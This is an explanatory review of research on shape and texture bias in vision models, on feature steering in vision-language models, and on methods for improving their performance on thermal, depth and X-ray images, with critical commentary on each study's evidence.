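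Cue-conflict images have the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. One study used a style-transfer program to combine pictures of 160 objects with 48 textures, making 1,280 such images in 16 categories. For an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. All four classifiers in the study had recognised the source pictures, so unfamiliar objects can't explain such answers.

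The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a model gives 60 answers that match the shape, 30 that match the texture and 10 that match neither. Its shape bias is 60 / (60 + 30), or 0.67, leaving out the 10 answers that match neither.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The same network reached 81% when trained on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, where texture no longer helped to identify the object. Its low score therefore came from the original training images, not the network's design.

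### Problems with the shape-bias score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a model recognises. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right. Its shape bias is 0.8, the same as for a model that gets 80% and 20% right.

People also agree less about the textures in these images than about the shapes. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify them, agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes on a version of kappa for several raters. The texture also covers both the background and the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it from the background changes the shape bias, even though the object's shape is the same.

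Kim's team built a replacement test that shows shapes and textures in separate images. In the new test, three open versions of CLIP all showed a bias towards shape, whereas the original test found a statistically significant bias in only one of them. However, the new test's shapes and textures come from different categories, so a model could appear biased towards shape just because the shape categories were easier for it.

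In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one feature at a time instead of putting features in conflict. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and two models kept.

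| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that classifiers like ResNet-50 depend mostly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. The table is weak evidence for that ranking of features because the changes made to the images aren't equally strong. By the team's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

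Comparisons between models are safer because all the models saw the same altered images. CLIP stayed within about 3 points of people in every column. This result matters for vision-language models because many of them reuse CLIP's encoder.

### Do vision-language models inherit their encoder's bias?

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024 on the original cue-conflict images. Each model chose among the 16 categories and, separately, described the image briefly. Shape bias averaged 61.6% for the multiple-choice question and 63.9% for the descriptions. On the multiple-choice question it ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP, so every model relied on shape much less than people do and much more than ResNet-50 does.

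The paper's own comparison doesn't support its claim that these models lean towards shape more than a plain vision encoder would. The team compared the shape bias of 11 models with that of each model's own encoder, used as a CLIP-style classifier. Five models had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one, and the average difference was less than 0.1 points. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. The models' higher shape bias compared with ResNet-50 therefore seems to come mostly from their encoders, which learned from captions.

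The language model still affects individual answers. Agreement between a model's errors and its encoder's had a kappa of 0.51 to 0.79, so the two often failed on different images. The full models also concentrated their probability on one answer. LLaVA-NeXT-7B usually gave nearly all of its probability to a single category, and its two most likely answers were the shape category and the texture category in only 17.7% of cases.

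### How far prompts move shape bias

Gavrikov and colleagues then told models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image. They also had a language model search for prompts that worked better. With InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most steerable example, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%. It was 68% with a neutral prompt, so prompts lowered it by up to 19 points and raised it by up to about 4. Because the search used the test images, the range might be narrower on new ones.

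According to the paper, prompting doesn't fundamentally change which feature a model relies on. Even with the prompt that worked best for texture, about half of the answers still followed shape, and a model with a larger language model was no easier to steer. Altering the image had a much bigger effect. Adding random noise, which hides texture, raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's shape bias from 59% to as much as 89.5%.

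The conclusion is reasonable for these images, but some of the resistance may come from the images themselves. When Geirhos's team told people to ignore the shape, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%. If people often can't tell what the texture is, a model may not be able to either, whatever the prompt.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that asking a model about an object's shape strengthens the model's internal signal for shape and weakens the one for colour. Asking about colour does the reverse, and the effect is larger for shape.

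### Other features in conflict

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, extended the method to seven other conflicts and tested recent open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. The images combine photographs of different objects:

- **Position.** Two photographs appear side by side, one above the other, or with one partly covering the other.
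- **Colour.** Three grey photographs fill the red, green and blue channels of one image.
- **Frequency.** The coarse, blurry forms (low frequencies) come from one photograph and the fine detail (high frequencies) from another. A related test splits each photograph into waves and takes their strengths (amplitude) from one and their positions (phase) from the other.
- **Meaning.** The name of one object is written across a picture of another.

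The bias towards a feature is its share of the answers that name any object in the image. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, with people's answers to the neutral question for comparison.

| Target | People | Neutral prompt | Best prompt | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 51.2 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Written word | 32.5 | 12.0 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Foreground | 59.5 | 52.9 | 68.4 | 99.3 |
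| Background | 40.5 | 47.1 | 63.2 | 97.3 |
| Coarse forms | 79.5 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 99.3 |
| Fine detail | 20.5 | 44.2 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| Red channel | 20.0 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
| Green channel | 71.2 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 86.2 |
| Blue channel | 8.8 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Amplitude | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The models had no common profile. Gemma-4-12B chose the left-hand object 72.2% of the time, while InternVL3.5-8B slightly preferred the right. The models differed most clearly from people in frequency, where none chose the coarse forms more than 61.0% of the time. Small models tended to follow the written word. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the pictured object only 29.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

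Prompts worked almost perfectly for halves of the image and written words, partly for foreground, background and frequency, and hardly at all for colour channels and amplitude. Showing a model five solved examples was even less useful. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to explain the pattern in examples that favoured the written word, 74% to 100% of the explanations were right, but the models then chose the word only 3% to 35% of the time.

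The researchers also trained simple linear classifiers to read each object from the models' internal vectors. Accuracy peaked at 96% to 99% for halves of the image and for objects and words, but at no more than 86% for foreground and background, 72% for frequency, 62% for amplitude and phase, and 49% for colour channels. They infer that prompts fail when the language model can't easily access the feature. This fits the overall order of the features, but it can't fully explain the results for foreground and background, which were fairly easy to read but still hard to steer with prompts.

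### Steering tokens

To get past this limit, the team trained steering tokens, which are 32 extra vectors that go into the vision encoder along with the image patches. The rest of the model stays unchanged. Each set of tokens targets one feature, and training minimises

−log p_t − λ log Σ_c p_c,

where p_t is the probability of the object shown in the target feature, the sum covers every object in the image, and λ is usually 5. If the image shows a cat in front of a truck and the target is the background, the first term rewards "truck". The second penalises answers such as "clock" that name something absent.

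The tokens raised the bias towards coarse forms to about 99% in both models tested, on object categories that weren't in the training images. The encoder's weights hadn't changed, so the encoder must already have been able to extract these forms.

Colour was harder. InternVL3.5-8B could reach 90% or more on each channel, but then 12% to 28% of its answers named objects that weren't in the image. The tests used only artificial combinations of photographs, so they don't show whether the tokens would help a model interpret a real drawing or a thermal image.

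### How models recognise an art style

Recognising an artistic style is less clear-cut than naming an object, because subject, colour and brushwork can all be clues. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026) examined which clues two open models, Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5, use to classify paintings and buildings. The paintings included 2,500 early modern works labelled Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo or Romanticism. Qwen3 classified 71% of these correctly and LLaVA-1.5 39%.

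The team cut each picture into 16 patches, asked the model for the style of each patch, and recorded its internal vector as it answered. They put these vectors into a matrix Z and approximated it as

Z ≈ UV,

where the columns of U are 128 recurring patterns, or concepts, and V says how strongly each concept is present in each patch. The values in V can't be negative, and the method pushes most of them towards zero, so a few concepts describe each patch. One concept covers black-and-white engravings with dense cross-hatching. A simple classifier that was given only the concepts could predict Qwen3's answer for a patch up to 95% of the time.

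To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers blurred the four patches of a picture whose concepts were most closely linked to the correct style, and compared this with blurring four random patches. Blurring the chosen patches lowered the probability of the correct answer more in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in nearly all of them. In one Romantic painting, the chosen patches contained a ship, blue water and birds.

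This is good evidence that the model used those parts of the picture. It doesn't show whether the model used the ship or the brushwork, because the blur removes both. In a second test, the team subtracted single concepts from the model's internal vectors. Removing a concept tended to lower the probability of the style it was linked to. This ties the answers to the concepts more directly, but many concepts mix subject and technique.

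Six art historians on the research team then judged the concepts. They found 93 of the 128 (73%) at least moderately coherent. In another test, with 50 artworks, they rated concepts without knowing which the model had linked to the picture and which were random. They judged 53 of the 75 linked concepts (71%) relevant to the model's answer, but fewer than one in ten of the random ones. The paper's conclusion gives 73% for relevance, but that is the figure for coherence.

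The disagreements were mostly about subject matter. The model linked trees and forests to Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Romantic painters painted many forests, so this clue often works, but it could mislead a model about a forest painted in another style. The style labels are also debatable, since the historians agreed only moderately with one another (kappa = 0.52).

### Things that have names

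Models also seem to do better with things they can name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a point on an object in one photograph and asked models to pick the matching point in another from four options. Some points were on parts with a common name, such as a bicycle pedal, and others on parts without one, such as a joint in the frame.

They ran similar tests with common shapes and random squiggles, and with paintings by artists the model could or couldn't identify. For the paintings, the task was to find another work in the same style. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy when it answered directly and when it reasoned in words first.

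| Content | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 |
| Parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 |
| Known painters | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Unknown painters | 47.8 | 37.2 |

Reasoning in words made the model much worse on squiggles and unknown painters. The researchers suggest that this reasoning turns the task into matching descriptions, which fails when the descriptions are vague or wrong. Comparing the model's internal vectors identified the matching squiggle 86.1% of the time. This may help explain why Fu's team found that full models often do worse than a direct readout of their encoders.

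Squiggles may look more alike than stars and circles do, so the team also taught models made-up names for the squiggles, using single images and no matching tasks. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names like "cup" and "brick", and to 62.8% with random strings of characters. Practice with the shapes probably accounts for some of the gain, but the names must matter too, because accuracy depended on which kind the model learned. Training directly on matching squiggles, without names, raised accuracy to 98.7% on new ones and also worked on mazes.

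The evidence on painters is weaker. Three of the four models did better with painters they recognised, but Gemma3-4B did slightly worse. Recognised painters may also have more distinctive styles, which could explain some of the difference. Comparisons of Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vectors were right 68.2% of the time for recognised painters and 51.2% for unrecognised ones, so part of the gap exists before the model generates any text.

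### From photographs to drawings and sensors

These experiments make it unlikely that models with CLIP-style encoders fail on stylised images mainly because they depend on photographic texture. Such encoders rely heavily on shape, and CLIP lost only about 5% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture. But a line drawing removes far more than the filter did, and the experiments didn't use images from BenchLMM or MultiTrust. They therefore don't show how much of a model's loss of accuracy on tattoos or handmade objects comes from texture, colour or local shape.

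It is also plausible that encoders learn to use shape from stylised training images. Training on repainted photographs taught ResNet-50 to use shape, and CLIP did badly on drawings when Mayilvahanan's team removed them from its training data. Measuring the shape bias of that version of CLIP would test this directly.

Claims about sensor images are still inference, because none of the vision-language experiments in this section used thermal, depth or X-ray images. The closest evidence is from Burgert and colleagues, who also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical and aerial images. The medical classifiers depended more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, except on chest X-rays, which are grey. The aerial classifiers depended more on texture. The useful features therefore vary with the type of image, and those a model learns to rely on in photographs may not work well on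 sensor images.

Those habits could explain some of the errors with colormaps. The results on names suggest that models may also struggle because two slightly different shades of orange in a thermal image have no separate names. Most models could barely tell which of two people was warmer. Researchers could test both ideas by blurring the outlines in thermal images but keeping the temperatures, or changing the colours but keeping the outlines, and seeing which answers change.

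## What improves performance on unfamiliar images?

Each remedy can also show what caused the errors. If a short explanation of the sensor corrects a model's answers, the model could probably interpret the image already and only needed to know what kind of image it was. If only training helps, the model was missing something that a prompt can't supply. But a remedy can also raise scores for unrelated reasons, such as teaching the model how to word its answers, so a gain is weak evidence about the cause without a good comparison.

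### Asking for the style first

Cai and colleagues reasoned that people often notice the style of an image before they identify what is in it. They therefore added one sentence to BenchLMM's questions: "Determine the style of the image before answering the question." They tried it on two models from 2023:

| Images | LLaVA-1.5-13B | With style prompt | InstructBLIP-13B | With style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
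| Artistic | 59.3 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| Photographs redrawn by DALL-E 3 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Sensor | 47.3 | 51.8 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| Application | 45.2 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 40.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.6 on photographs without the prompt. The prompt closed about 38% of the gap to that score for artistic images and 16% for sensor images.

On sensor images, LLaVA-1.5's score rose by 11.3 points for baggage X-rays and 6.6 for infrared images, but changed by at most 0.3 for medical X-rays and MRI scans. The prompt may have helped the model recognise the type of image but couldn't provide medical knowledge. InstructBLIP's results don't fit that explanation, because it gained 0.2 points on baggage X-rays and 4.1 on MRI scans.

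The experiment lacks two controls: a neutral instruction, such as "Look at the image carefully before answering," and the style prompt on ordinary photographs. If photographs also gained 5 points, the prompt would be helping with images in general, and scores would still drop as much from photographs to artistic images. The prompt may also have changed answer length, which could have affected the scores because BenchLMM's judge was unreliable.

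Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more, since LLaVA-1.5 gained more than InstructBLIP. But the results on redrawn photographs are evidence against this, because InstructBLIP was the stronger model there by 6.9 points and gained slightly less.

### Explaining how the sensor works

Shrivastava and colleagues gave models a few extra sentences explaining that thermal images record emitted heat and that any colours come from a colormap. For the temperature questions, they also explained how the colour bar relates colours to degrees. The table shows three models' scores without and with these explanations. The first two rows use driving scenes.

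| Task | InternVL3-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal or ordinary image? (accuracy) | 96% → 97% | 71% → 96% | 95% → 96% |
| Counting people (average error) | 2.70 → 2.53 | 3.78 → 3.20 | 3.70 → 2.90 |
| Which of two people is warmer? (accuracy) | 51% → 50% | 41% → 51% | 40% → 41% |
| Temperature at a marked point (error, °C) | 5.28 → 4.30 | 4.75 → 4.46 | 6.32 → 5.95 |
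| Temperature of a body part from 2 feet (error, °C) | 1.01 → 2.04 | 1.05 → 1.63 | 2.15 → 2.45 |

They conclude that the explanation corrects confusion about the type of image but can't make up for a lack of training on thermal data. The main evidence that it corrects confusion is Qwen's 25-point gain from a starting score of 71%. However, the same model scored 99% on this task in the benchmark's main results, without any explanation. The 71% may therefore be due to a difference in setup, and the explanation may have fixed a problem the model doesn't usually have.

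The second part is better supported. Performance on comparing two people remained close to chance, and errors at marked points stayed well above the roughly 2.7 degrees a constant guess would give.

At all three distances tested, all three models got worse at estimating the temperature of body parts when the prompt told them to use the colour bar. Without that instruction, InternVL3 and Qwen may have been giving typical skin temperatures. Their errors from 2 feet were about the same as those from guessing one temperature every time. With the instruction, they may have tried to match the colours and been less accurate than when they guessed.

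### Turning an infrared image into an ordinary one

Instead of explaining the unfamiliar image, Zhang and colleagues, who built IF-Bench, give the model a more familiar version of it. Their method, GenViP, has three steps:

1. An image-editing model receives the infrared image with an instruction to translate it into the corresponding visible-light image.
2. The vision-language model receives both images, and the prompt explains that the second is a translation of the first.
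3. A short text explains that brightness in an infrared image usually reflects temperature, and that different materials at the same temperature can differ in brightness.

The method is called training-free, which is true of the vision-language model but not of the best image editor. To train that editor, the researchers started with more than 370,000 pairs of infrared and ordinary images, removed poorly matched pairs and any that closely resembled IF-Bench's images, and fine-tuned an open editor on 50,000 of the rest.

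They then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of the method:

| Input | Average of ten skills | Counting | Spatial relations | Recognising actions | Finding hot and cold areas | Explaining heat patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared image | 71.1 | 42.7 | 49.5 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.6 |
| Infrared image and text | 71.2 | 42.7 | 51.6 | 71.9 | 62.5 | 93.0 |
| Translated image | 69.2 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 77.8 |
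| Both images | 73.2 | 49.3 | 55.6 | 80.4 | 55.0 | 87.3 |
| Both images and text | 74.2 | 48.3 | 55.8 | 80.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

The third row helps to separate two causes of error, missing information and unfamiliar appearance. The editor receives only the infrared image, so the translation can't contain any new measurements of the scene. If the model recognises actions better in the translation, the infrared image must have held enough information for those answers, and the model had trouble with its appearance. Heat questions got harder because the translation discards most of the temperature information.

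The gain in counting is only 3.4 points, or about two questions if counting has an average share of the 680 questions. Spatial relations and actions also improved, so luck is a less likely explanation. Part of the improvement with both images could come from showing the model the scene twice. Sending the infrared image twice would test that.

The text had the opposite effect to the translation. On its own, the text helped with heat but did not help with counting, and it lowered the score for locating objects from 60.3 to 55.1, so the average barely changed.

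A translated image can also be wrong. Thushara and colleagues warn that an editor may invent details that look plausible in an ordinary photograph. For example, a translation that turned a warm patch of ground into a person could cause a model that relies on it to answer wrongly. Zhang and colleagues found unnatural colours and slightly misplaced objects in some translations, including those from leading commercial editors.

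### Smaller gains for larger models

GenViP raised the average score by 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 3.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.7 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger models gained less because they have less room to improve and may already cope better with unfamiliar images.

Less room to improve can't fully explain the smaller gains in stronger models. The 3-billion-parameter model got 34.0% of the answers wrong without GenViP, so a gain of 4.8 points removed about 14% of its errors. The same calculation gives 11% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The translation corrected a smaller share of the stronger models' errors, as well as a smaller number. This fits the second explanation, although a strong model's remaining errors may also be of a kind that no translation can fix.

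The translation seems to have made it harder for some small models to read heat. InternVL3.5-4B's score on finding hot and cold areas fell from 58.4 to 49.8, even though it still received the original infrared image. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B's score on the same questions rose from 71.6 to 74.1.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models come in two versions, one that answers immediately and one that first writes out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 such pairs on IF-Bench, using infrared images without GenViP. Reasoning raised the average score by only 0.34 points. Scores rose by 4.2 points for finding hot and cold areas and 4.4 for explaining heat patterns, but fell by 4.9 for locating objects and 1.7 for recognising actions.

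The effect of reasoning on infrared images also differed between model families, so it is misleading to treat these averages as a general effect. The nine InternVL3.5 models gained an average of 6.7 points on explaining heat patterns, while the four Qwen3-VL models lost 1.6. On locating objects, the Qwen3-VL models lost 9.1 points and the InternVL3.5 models lost 2.9.

Reasoning helped most with questions that depend partly on general knowledge, such as why an engine is warm. Some of these can be answered from the wording of the question, so the gain may not reflect better use of the image. Locating an object usually means choosing between sets of coordinates, and describing the scene in words probably would not make a position more exact. Similarly, Shahgir's team found that reasoning in words made a model worse at matching squiggles.

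### Training on thermal images

Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on ThermEval. They split the questions into three parts and tested the model on questions it hadn't been trained on.

| Task | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people in driving scenes, error | 3.55 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Which of two people is warmer? | 44% | 58% | 84% |
| Ranking one person's forehead, nose and chest | 32% | 56% | 54% |
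| Temperature at a marked point, error | 2.88 | 1.55 | 2.73 |
| Temperature of a body part, error | 2.14 | 1.03 | 2.04 |

The errors in estimating temperature fell to about half of what a constant guess would give, so the model learned to do more than repeat a typical temperature. But it may not have learned to read the image. When the researchers edited the picture to make a body part warmer or cooler, the trained model's answers hardly changed. It could have learned to estimate skin temperature from the numbers at the ends of the colour bar, which stayed the same in that test.

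The split may also have made the test too easy. The researchers say they balanced the three parts by task, but they do not mention keeping all the questions about one image or person in the same part. The temperature questions come from about 1,000 images of 35 people, so the model could have trained on other questions about the same pictures. Testing it on new people with a different camera would be more convincing.

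Training helped least, relative to human performance, on the task of comparing two people. The trained model scored 58%, which is at the upper end of what guessing would usually give, so it may have learned little about this task. Knowing typical temperatures also helps least on this task.

### A much larger infrared training set

In *IRGPT*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2025) trained a model on far more data. They collected about 260,000 infrared images from 63 public datasets and paired them with text. For 84,284 images with a matching photograph, a language model described the photograph, and the researchers adapted the description for the infrared image. For most of the others, a program wrote the text from existing labels. Descriptions of photographs contain little about temperature, so much of this training probably teaches a model to recognise objects rather than to judge temperature.

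IRGPT starts from InternVL2-8B. In the first stage, Cao and colleagues trained the vision encoder and the connector on images with descriptions, moving from easy examples to hard ones. An example counted as easy if the infrared image looked like an ordinary one and the text matched it well. In the second stage, they trained the connector and the language model on questions in the same format as the test.

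The test has nine tasks. The table averages the six where a higher score is better, including recognising objects and scenes.

| Model | Without second stage | With second stage |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, no first stage | 42.1 | 77.4 |
| IRGPT, hard examples first | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| IRGPT, random order | 51.2 | 79.9 |
| IRGPT, easy examples first | 54.8 | 81.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which raised InternVL2-8B's score by 35 points without the special first stage. The complete method added another 3.6 points, about 1 of which came from the order of the examples.

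Some of those 35 points must come from learning how to answer. One task asks whether a statement about the positions of objects is correct, so guessing should score about 50%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 23.7% before fine-tuning and 95.1% after. A score that far below chance suggests the model often didn't give a usable answer.

Some of the final scores are also surprisingly good. In pictures of large crowds, IRGPT's counts were off by an average of 0.8 people, compared with 60.4 for the original InternVL2-8B. Many infrared datasets consist of video frames, and Cao and colleagues thinned these out to reduce repetition. Similar frames may still have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would be worth checking.

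### Training a model to reject tempting answers

For training, Chung and colleagues used only 600 images, 200 each from thermal, depth and X-ray sensors, with six questions per image. None of these images are in their benchmark, VS-TDX. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning is weak because it raises the probability of the right answer without directly lowering the probability of wrong ones. During training, the probability of wrong answers also rose, especially those that would suit a photograph.

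Their method therefore adds a second term to the training loss, which compares the right answer y⁺ with three wrong ones, y₁⁻ to y₃⁻. Each answer gets a score r, which is twice the average log-probability of its tokens (the short pieces of text that the model generates). The added term is

−(1/3) Σᵢ log σ( r(y⁺) − r(yᵢ⁻) − 0.2 ),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the right answer has a score of −1.0 and each wrong one has −1.2. The difference of 0.2 only just meets the margin, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the wrong answers' scores to −3.0, the loss falls to 0.15. The model can therefore reduce this loss by making the wrong answers less likely, even if the right answer's probability stays the same.

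The table shows accuracy on questions about what the sensor measured, averaged over Phantom-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B.

| Sensor | No training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With wrong answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 54.6 | 76.2 | 84.7 |
| Depth | 25.9 | 48.5 | 74.6 |
| X-ray | 65.7 | 77.1 | 82.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain on thermal and X-ray images in Chung and colleagues' results, although they describe it as largely ineffective. Depth images were the only type on which the added wrong answers contributed slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning.

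Such large gains from 600 images suggest that the models could already extract much of the information they needed and had to learn what it meant. Training improved counting far less, by an average of 5.4 points across the three models and three sensors. Wen's results on baggage X-rays support the same explanation, since training only the language model greatly improved object naming.

However, the researchers generated the wrong answers for training in the same way as the wrong options in the test, so a model could learn to recognise that kind of wrong option without understanding the sensor any better. Questions with free-text answers, or with options written by someone else, would show how much of the gain comes from understanding the sensor better.

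### A separate encoder for thermal images

Fine-tuning on a new sensor can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues avoid it. Thushara and colleagues avoid this risk in Thermo-VL by leaving an existing model, Molmo-7B, unchanged and adding a second encoder for thermal images. This encoder was first trained to fill in hidden patches of infrared images.

Thermo-VL takes an ordinary and a thermal image of the same scene, lined up so that each patch shows the same spot in both. If R is the vector for a patch of the ordinary image, the model replaces it with

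R + αΔR,

where ΔR is a correction based on the thermal image, the ordinary image and the question. The gate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to add. In a dark street, the correction might add evidence of a pedestrian to a patch that is almost black in the photograph.

| Images given | Molmo-7B | Thermo-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 88.7 | 88.7 | 83.0 |
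| Thermal only | 81.2 | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| Both | 75.8 | 89.0 | 76.3 |

Performance on ordinary images is identical because the part of the model that processes them didn't change. The new encoder made little difference on thermal images alone, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on them without such an encoder. Nearly all of the benefit came from combining the ordinary and thermal images. Molmo did worse with both images than with either alone, so Thermo-VL may have mainly fixed a problem with handling pairs of images.

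Thermo-VL also trained on about 54,000 questions, while the other models had no such training. Training Molmo on the same questions without the extra encoder would show whether the encoder was necessary. The design seems to matter, because accuracy on pairs fell from 89.0% to 82.3% when the team removed the part that uses the question to select thermal information.

### Do the gains carry over?

Thermo-VL's gains carried over to RGB-Th-Bench, another team's set of questions about pairs of ordinary and thermal images, where it scored 69.2% and Molmo scored 60.8%. Wen's baggage model also kept part of its advantage on scans from another dataset. In both cases, the new images came from the same kind of sensor as the original ones.

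It is harder to establish whether training on images from one sensor improves performance on images from another. The 600 training images for VS-TDX covered all three sensors in the test, and IRGPT's main results are only for infrared images. A model that has learned that brightness can mean heat might more easily learn that it can also mean distance, or it might wrongly interpret brightness as heat in images from other sensors. Training on two sensors and testing on the third would help to settle this.

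It is also unclear how most of these methods affect performance on ordinary images. Thermo-VL avoids any loss by design, but it needs two cameras whose images line up, and Thushara and colleagues haven't tested what happens when they don't. GenViP also leaves the vision-language model unchanged, but it has to run an image editor on every infrared picture.

### Telling a model to abstain

When a model can't interpret an image, declining to answer is often safer than guessing. Wang and Nalisnick (2026) found that a prompt to abstain worked on natural images but not on galaxy images. Abstaining would probably be more useful on galaxy images because they are less familiar to models.

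To abstain, a model has to detect that it can't interpret the image, which is probably difficult. If it mistakes a thermal image for a grey photograph, it may answer anyway. Hu and Chen found a related problem with thermal video, where how often a model declined to answer depended much more on which model it was than on whether the right answer was available.
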